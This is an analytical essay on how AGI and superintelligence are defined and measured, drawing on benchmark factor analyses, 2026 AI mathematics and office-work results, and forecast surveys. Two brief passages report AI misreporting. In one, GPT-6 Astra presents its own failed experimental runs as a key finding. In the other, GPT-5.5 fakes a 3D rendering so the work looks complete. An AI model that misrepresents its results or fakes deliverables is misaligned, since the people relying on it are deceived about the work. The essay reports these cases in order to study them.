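Kelly's prediction about trade-offs could still be correct, but a trade-off limits what a machine can do with a fixed amount of resources, and machines can have far more resources than people. Suppose a person has 100 units of computing to divide among ten skills and a machine has 10,000. If the machine divides them evenly, it has 1,000 for each skill, ten times the person's entire supply. A specialised machine that used all 10,000 on one skill would probably beat the general machine at that skill, but most definitions compare a superintelligence with people rather than with other machines. The comparison with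 industry is also weaker for software, because one program can call on thousands of others, while a crane can't also carry a sewing machine, a printing press and a kiln.

### Savants and strange intelligence

In *The Global Brain Argument*, the philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the usual assumption that AI will progress from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. She describes "savant systems", which far exceed people at some things and fall far below them at others. She includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, which surpass people in many ways but have had trouble with simple tasks like counting. To match a normal human in every ability, these systems would have to get worse at what they do best. Schneider therefore doubts that a humanlike stage must come before superintelligence, and warns that anyone who waits for one may be caught off guard.

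Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop her argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They call human level a shifting standard, because people stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence once machines mastered it. They also find the standard hard to justify, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and nobody measures machines against apes. Their main objection is that any overall score would be arbitrary. Someone could list every kind of task, weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible list could give a very different number.

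Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose describing an intelligence as familiar or strange, depending on how closely it resembles ours. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have yet met. This affects how to interpret an AI's mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways no person would notice, and some critics take this as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people just as absurdly, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine can do anything else well.

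They expect savant-like machines to be much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. Their argument about weights doesn't support this forecast, because Machine B comes out ahead without any weights. The forecast depends on their claim that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains. Chess gives some reason to doubt that claim. Grandmasters kept an edge over engines in long-term planning for years, but it largely disappeared as the engines improved, even though engines work very differently from grandmasters.

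Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". If the correlations are strong, one number would summarise a system fairly well, even if its exact value depended on the choice of weights.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also deny that human intelligence is general, but they keep superhuman AI as a goal. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easier to us than chess, although chess is much easier for a computer. They even question whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good at chess, since he plays poorly compared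 with a modern program.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. This is true, but solving most possible problems would help no one, so failing at them is a weak reason to call people narrow.

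They would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, as well as learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills, and leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Since learning takes resources, they expect the best systems to specialise. Training one model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes so well because it was designed for that task. They therefore argue that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein shapes and fold laundry.

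The proposal still requires a way to rank systems that learn different tasks at different speeds. If one system learns a language in an hour and surgery in a year, and another does the reverse, somebody has to decide which learns faster overall. Taken literally, the proposal is also a demanding definition of superintelligence, because it covers every task humans can do.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue for specialisation, but those theorems concern average performance over all possible problems and don't rule out a system that is good at all the useful ones. A collection of specialists behind a single interface might satisfy everyone in this dispute, since Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists and buyers could get the same work from it as from a generalist.

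### How much one factor explains

Psychologists have argued about a single scale for people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains the pattern. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many tests. A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the one weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among test-takers. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at *r*, that combination captures

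share = (1 + (K − 1)*r*) / K

The first principal component explains 20% of the variance in scores on five unrelated tests, and 77% if the five tests all correlate at 0.71. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure for people is typically 40–60%.

Researchers can do the same with AI by treating each model as a test-taker. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell's team used 29 models and that the largest factor, comprehension, accounted for 33% of the variance the tests shared. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), used 591 models and attributed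 65.6% of the variance on 12 tests to one general factor. A single factor didn't fit their data well, so they included a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The average correlation between tests in Burnell's data was 0.56, so the first principal component must capture at least 56% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues split this common variation among three correlated factors.

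Later studies also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one large factor and two smaller ones that were still larger than expected by chance. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, covered a wide range of benchmarks, including tests of video and computer use.

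| Study | Test-takers and tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 models | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2023 | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Models with at least 8 scores, tests from 2023 onwards | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, 2026 | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation*, 2026 | A large collection of benchmarks | Almost 70% |
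| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 models, 5 tests | 90%, or 77% allowing for release date |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different methods and the tests differ in variety. A sample that spans many years also produces high correlations almost automatically, because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on any test. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, in which the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

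Krakauer corrected for release dates by calculating how much better or worse each model was than expected for its date. This lowered the largest component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so steady progress explains some of the component but not most of it. He also compared models released close together, and found that the component captured 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He thinks the fall reflects companies' growing specialisation, but with only seven models in each group, it could easily be chance.

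His claim that specialisms trade off against one another is weaker still. After removing the general component, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and inferred that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But his five tests have almost equal weights in that component, so removing it leaves each model with five numbers that add up to roughly zero. Five such numbers with similar spreads must correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the models can do. The pairs that remain positively correlated may still be informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

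### Shared budgets and shared data

A large common factor doesn't show that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be developed on its own, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all.

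A little arithmetic shows how the contingent world can imitate the deep one. Suppose a model's score on each test is the size of its developer's budget plus a bit of skill specific to that test, and the specific skills are unrelated. If budgets have a variance of 4 and each specific skill has a variance of 1, any two tests correlate at

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

By the earlier formula, the largest component then accounts for 84% of the variance on five tests. Among developers with equal budgets, the correlation would be zero. Similarly, rich cities tend to have both better hospitals and better orchestras because they can spend more on each.

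There is evidence that something like this happens. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size, and larger models cost more to train. Companies also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known tests. Correcting for release date doesn't remove these influences, because two models released in the same month can have very different budgets.

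Epoch AI's second component, which is much smaller and only borderline significant, supports the same conclusion. Models that score high on it are good at long computer tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has concentrated on such tasks. If one ability determined performance on every task, that effort should have improved mathematics as well. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in later models, though the gap in mathematics had nearly closed in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Epoch AI considers this only weak evidence for the contingent world.

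If machine abilities improve together only because developers invest in all of them, that isn't necessarily reassuring to someone who wants to know how capable machines will become. Developers could keep improving every ability at once for as long as they could pay for it. But abilities that nobody paid to improve would fall behind, and machines would remain much better at some tasks than at others.

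These analyses also can't show whether machines rank above people, because the test-takers are all machines. An extension of Epoch AI's index from late summer 2026 added human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Most people find abstract puzzles like those in ARC easy and are close to guessing on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't fit both orders of difficulty, so the extension used four. The best models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge and probably between average people and experts on abstract puzzles. Only 6% of the possible scores were filled in, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on one scale.

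Even a reliable ranking wouldn't show how far one system is ahead of another. Epoch AI calls the scale of its index arbitrary and sets it by giving an older Claude model 130 points and GPT-5 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A definition that requires a fixed margin, as Chalmers's comparison with a mouse does, needs a scale on which equal steps are equal increases in intelligence, as well as a ranking.

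### Ten abilities and their average

Researchers can decide in advance which abilities matter, instead of extracting one factor from existing tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least matches the breadth and strength of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, a stricter standard than matching a typical human. Each ability contributes up to ten percentage points to the total score.

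| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, GPT-5's 57% was still the newest score on Hendrycks and colleagues' website, so the figures don't cover later models. Both models scored zero for storing memories, which means neither could keep learning from experience after training.

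Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They consider the inability to store memories perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI, and warn that workarounds can hide such gaps. For example, a user can paste an entire project into a model's working memory each time they use it, which makes up for missing long-term memory until the project becomes too large.

The comparison fits badly with adding up the scores, as they partly admit. They give the example of a system that could score 90% overall but be unable to form new memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to averaging. Averaging the ten scores puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, but multiplying them together and taking the tenth root, which is another common kind of average, would give it zero.

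Like the percentile levels, this scale has a ceiling, so a model that proves theorems no mathematician can prove gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that has mastered calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, using Bostrom's 2014 wording.

### Jagged profiles and demand scales

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that AI help greatly improved the consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The consultants couldn't easily tell beforehand which tasks AI would help with. A model's average score is therefore a poor guide for a user, who needs to know whether the model will get the next task right.

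*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes jaggedness to training data. Text and pictures record what people did but little of what went on in their heads, so models learn some abilities poorly. If this is right, training models on recordings of how people think should make their abilities more even, and the gaps would come from how developers train models rather than from a limit on machines.

In a January 2026 report for Google DeepMind, *Characterizing model jaggedness supports safety and usability* (cited in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026), Morris and colleagues argued that describing a model's jaggedness helps to make it safer and easier to use. The percentile levels they devised earlier needed only a system's rank on each task, but a description of jaggedness also has to cover how performance differs between neighbouring tasks.

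Hernández-Orallo's group uses a method called demand scales, which rates each test question by how much it demands of several abilities, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of a subject. The group then finds the level of each demand at which a model's success rate falls to one half. A model might answer questions that require a lot of chemistry knowledge but fail when they also require keeping track of many steps. Because the ratings describe the questions, adding a weak model to the sample doesn't change a strong model's profile, whereas it can in a factor analysis.

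The group's *ADELE technical blog* illustrates a problem with factor analysis of models by noting that Burnell found three factors while Ilić and Gignac found one. The method requires tests that cover nearly all the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people, and machines may need different ones, just as children need different tests from adults. Demand scales have a similar weakness, because an ability that nobody has written a scale for won't appear in the profile.

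### Experiments that could settle the matter

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained on and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. But outsiders don't know what data developers trained their models on, so they can't tell which benchmarks count as unusual. Even a strong correlation might only mean that bigger budgets help with unusual tasks too.

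A developer could run a better test. Starting from one partly trained model, it could make twenty copies, give each the same amount of extra training in a different skill, and test every copy on all twenty. The copies would share the same earlier data and the same budget, so neither could explain the results. The useful number would be

spillover = average gain on the other skills / gain on the trained skill

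where the gains are measured in a common unit, such as the spread of scores among existing models. If the copy trained in chemistry gains 20 points there and 3 on average elsewhere, its spillover is 0.15. Values near 1 for every copy would be strong evidence of one underlying ability, and values near 0 would mean that the common factor came mostly from shared budgets and data. If the spillover were large only among related skills, such as mathematics and physics, there would be several broad abilities, as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory proposes for people.

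That experiment wouldn't show whether a machine can be above people at everything, since a developer in the contingent world could still pay to make a machine better than people at one skill after another. An open contest could test Kelly's prediction by offering prizes for any useful mental task that people still do better than a given system when both have the same time and tools. Finding a few such tasks early on would prove little, because developers could train the system on them. Kelly would be right if contestants kept finding new ones after many rounds of training. If the prizes went unclaimed for years, it would be hard to keep calling "smarter than humans" meaningless, even if the system's lead were much larger on some tasks than on others.

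## What the definitions say about the AI systems of 2026

People who agree about everything an AI system did in 2026 can still disagree about whether it was an AGI, a superintelligence or neither. This happens easily because the evidence is so uneven. AI systems settled mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but in the same months the strongest models produced charts and research reports that an employer would not have accepted.

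### Proofs, forecasts and office work

On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. One consequence of the conjecture concerns dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known fast method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody has a fast method. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

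Later that month, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found the proof on 18 October. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, followed a day later.

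On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035*. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers compared the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, in case the code proved something easier. They also ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages.

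Claude did not find this proof alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude had failed in an earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a related advance.

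Human forecasters have lost most of their lead over AI systems. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points a year earlier.

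The results for ordinary office work are much weaker. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the work by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the two leading models met 65% of the graders' requirements. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task.

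That result sounds worse than it is. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, so the remaining tasks are partly a selection of what models can't do. The standard is also close to all-or-nothing. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all ten is

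0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

If the chance of meeting each requirement were 0.98, the chance of meeting all of them would be 0.82. A fairly modest improvement in reliability could therefore take a model from failing most tasks to passing most of them. Many employees' first drafts would probably miss a requirement too.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, videos and web apps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The Decoder reports that the best agents now complete 16% of the projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. It also reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on a separate set of 91 office tasks and fully solved 3% of them. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed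 details that required combining several sources. Both sets of results predate Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what the newest models can do.

### Five verdicts on the same evidence

| Definition | Do the systems of 2026 qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | They surpass the best mathematicians at some proofs, but they only tie with professional forecasters and fall short of ordinary staff at research. |
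| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Superhuman at some kinds of proof, probably still "emerging" as general systems | They seem to do worse than the median professional on too many kinds of non-physical work. |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | No | A single employee can still beat them at many tasks, so a large group of experts can too. |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | Almost certainly not | A system that could outplan all of humanity should forecast better than ten professionals. |
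| No single level exists | The question has no general answer | They are ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so their overall rank depends on the weights. |

Bostrom's 2014 wording is more open to argument. It requires an intellect to greatly outperform humans in virtually all domains of interest. If "humans" means typical people, the systems of 2026 greatly outperform them at programming, advanced mathematics and probably forecasting. But anyone who calls the systems superintelligent on that basis still has to explain why office work isn't a domain of interest, or why failures there are rare enough to ignore.

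The general grade in Morris and colleagues' scheme is the hardest to settle. A system exactly at the median should match or beat a randomly chosen professional about half the time. On freelance projects, the system tested did so 16% of the time, well short of competent. But these projects rely heavily on graphical software, and the same system might reach the median at writing or data analysis. Epoch AI's results don't settle the grade either, because its staff may be better than the median researcher. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to be AGI, their term for the competent grade.

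The evidence about overwhelming superintelligence is indirect, because none of these tests involves people trying to stop the machine. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could have given someone with limited access to a computer much wider control of it. The skill of finding and repairing such flaws would be useful to both attackers and defenders, and the result doesn't show which side would win.

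### DeepMind's test applied to mathematics

Local smoothing comes close to what DeepMind's definition requires. The definition gives its hypothetical experts ten years and the technology of 2010, while real mathematicians had 35 years, the last 16 with better technology, and didn't find a proof. The definition gives the AI only one year. According to a Quanta Magazine account that Torres summarises, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

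A bigger difficulty is that the specialists' failure doesn't prove that DeepMind's imaginary group would have failed, because that group is much larger. If 500 specialists had each spent a tenth of their time on local smoothing since 1991, they would have put in 1,750 person-years, while 30,000 experts working for ten years would put in 300,000. If each person-year had one chance in 10,000 of producing a proof, the specialists would have had only a 16% chance of success, and the larger group would almost certainly have succeeded.

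This calculation overestimates the large group, because its members would often try the same ideas. There may not be 30,000 people in the world who could become expert enough to help. If a real research field can stand in for the group, the proofs of local smoothing and the Unique Games Conjecture pass. The Riemann hypothesis had attracted far more effort over 167 years, but its proof is weaker evidence about what a system can do by itself, because an expert guided the search for months.

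The definition also requires a system to succeed "reliably", which a list of successes can't show because it leaves out the failures. The system needs a higher success rate than experts on problems chosen in advance. It doesn't need to solve every famous problem, since the experts wouldn't either. If OpenAI's models produced 377 results from 400 attempts, they would be extraordinarily reliable. The same results from 100,000 attempts would still be valuable, but the success rate would be under 0.4%.

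It also matters what counts as a mathematical task. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis is enough if the task is to establish that the hypothesis is true, but the work of explaining why it is true has hardly begun. Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, thinks that extracting the ideas will take years. A correct proof that people can read is currently harder to get than a certified one that nobody fully understands. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written for people to read. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

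Even if the systems met the standard in all of mathematics, they would fail the requirement to win at "virtually all tasks". The human group can rely on its best member, so if one designer at Epoch AI draws a better chart than the model, a group of 30,000 that includes her does too. The exact meaning of "virtually all" doesn't affect the result, because no sensible allowance for exceptions would cover most freelance projects.

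### Who says that AGI has arrived

Latent Space reports that, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI was here. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's original puzzles. The model earned the puzzle score using software that preserved its reasoning between steps. MindStudio objects that OpenAI compared this score with those older models had earned under less favourable conditions. It adds that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

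OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's claim is hard to reconcile with this definition. His company's model failed to meet the staff standard on all of Epoch AI's tasks, and OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. A definition based on difficult reasoning problems would support his claim much better.

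Goldfeder and colleagues cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that AGI already existed. Their case rested mainly on breadth, since chatbots could discuss almost any subject and follow instructions for tasks they hadn't been specifically trained to do. If breadth is enough, a model can be AGI and still do many things badly. Someone who thinks AGI must do those things as well as a skilled person will reject the claim even if they accept all the examples.

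The business professor Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), defines AGI as AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, but he still concludes that Fable 5.2 is only "almost" AGI. In one of his tests, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard that apparently had no public instructions, and wrote six games for it at the first attempt. In another, he asked for a website that made W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course enjoyable. Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game. The model didn't identify either problem, so he had to point them out.

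Mollick and Brockman judged different models, but the newer and generally stronger one got the more cautious verdict, so their standards probably differ. The verdict depends largely on whether a system must recognise bad work without help. People who grade only the final product after several rounds of feedback will consider the Auden site a success, but an employer who wants to hand over the task entirely will consider it a failure.

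Some people in the January debate already called current systems superintelligent, usually because the systems program so well. They disagreed with their critics about how wide a range of tasks superintelligence requires. Genewein and colleagues exclude any system that is superhuman in only one domain, so a system that programs better than anyone in the world wouldn't qualify without other abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea of general intelligence altogether, so more test results are unlikely to persuade them.

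### Tasks that a computer can check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A proof in Lean is verifiable because a computer can check it, so developers can let a model make thousands of attempts and reward the ones that pass. They have no comparable way to check whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking.

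Hong and colleagues found the same pattern, with models doing better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch AI's graphics, but the one it made contained too much information for readers to follow easily. Forecasting also fits the pattern, since it requires judgement but can eventually be scored against what happens.

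It is less clear that the chasm is growing. Freelance projects are mostly open-ended, and success on them rose more than sixfold in eight months. But many tests of verifiable work have reached their ceilings. A model that scores 98% on FrontierMath can gain only two more points, while its score on freelance work can keep rising, so the gap between the two scores could shrink even if its mathematical ability were improving faster. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, also shows a modest difference between two verifiable subjects, mathematics and software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

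Work that seems concrete is also harder to check than it looks. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D model, and according to The Decoder, a judge could catch this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. If developers reward results that merely look right, models may learn to produce more convincing fakes. Progress on open-ended work therefore depends partly on finding better ways to judge it.

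### Results that would change the verdicts

Under the scheme of Morris and colleagues, a system could reasonably be graded competent in general if it matched or beat the professional on half of the freelance projects and on half of similar projects in other non-physical fields. A grade of expert would require about 90%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the projects in such tests are fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that a machine could do the whole job. Someone who defines AGI by jobs would want a system to do one for a year, including dealing with clients who change their minds and colleagues who want opposite things.

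Bostrom's 1998 definition requires a large margin over the best people. In forecasting, the bots would need a lead at least as wide as the one the professionals held a year earlier. A test of wisdom and social skills could give the same difficult case, such as a family quarrel over an inheritance, to the system and to several respected mediators. After a year, the people involved would judge the advice without knowing who gave it. If they judged the system's advice best in nearly all of hundreds of cases, and similar contests in the sciences and arts had the same result, the system would meet the definition.

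To test a system against DeepMind's definition, outside experts could list 100 unsolved problems from many fields before anyone ran it. Suppose that, based on the fields' past records, we would expect people to solve 15 of them in ten years. The system would have to solve more than 15 in one year, with no expert steering it, and a second list should give a similar result. The system would also have to beat whole firms at large projects such as designing an airliner.

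Testing for overwhelming superintelligence with a real attack would be reckless, because the attack might succeed. Researchers could instead set the system against human teams in isolated simulations of computer networks, markets and supply chains, and let the defenders use other AI systems. Repeated losses to well-prepared defenders would support the current conclusion that the system is not overwhelmingly superintelligent, and repeated wins would be a strong warning, though a simulation can't show how people would respond to a real attack or whether they would notice it in time.

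Those who deny that there is a single level would have less to object to if one system matched the best person at every proposed task and did better at some, because the weights given to different tasks would no longer matter. If a human designer reliably drew even one kind of chart better, the weights would matter again, though perhaps only to someone who gave that task a very large weight.

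## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Forecasts made since 2023 for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because many are predicting different events. Surveys show the effect of the definition best, because researchers can ask similar people about nearly the same event in different words.

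### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A question about "full automation of labor", which requires machines to do the same for every occupation, had 774 answers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

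The two dates should be close together. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as reading scans, operating and talking to families, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at surgery. Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage. If the first event brings the second with it, then for any year *t*

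P(all occupations by *t*) ≥ P(all tasks by *t*)

The survey forecasts that machines will be able to do every occupation 69 years after they can do every task, which is the wrong way round. An occupation also requires a worker to combine tasks for months on end, but "every task" ought to include that work too.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured more physical work, or estimated when employers would actually replace everybody.

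The last explanation gets some support from a mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. The report describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which respondents were told in the survey question to disregard. This misreading is easy to make, though it may not have been a person who made it, because language models wrote most of the report's first draft.

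Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which can turn a modest difference in opinion into a difference of decades in the combined forecast. Suppose 10% of respondents think an event is centuries away. The average reaches 50% once the others are about 56% confident that the event has happened. If 45% think it is centuries away, the others have to be 91% confident, which may take many more years. This is consistent with the wording having much less effect on the date for a 10% chance, which was 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

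The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't an accident of one sample. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers put full automation 122 years away.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents in 2023 gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34 years away.

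### A stricter question in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey, from April and May 2026, that used an unusually detailed definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The institute asked when most of its expert panel would agree that such a system existed.

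The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other forecasting questions, said 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century, so they leave out the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional probabilities were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall 50% date is roughly 2057. Combining the medians of two answers is only approximate, but the result is about seven years later than a headline of "AGI by 2050" would suggest.

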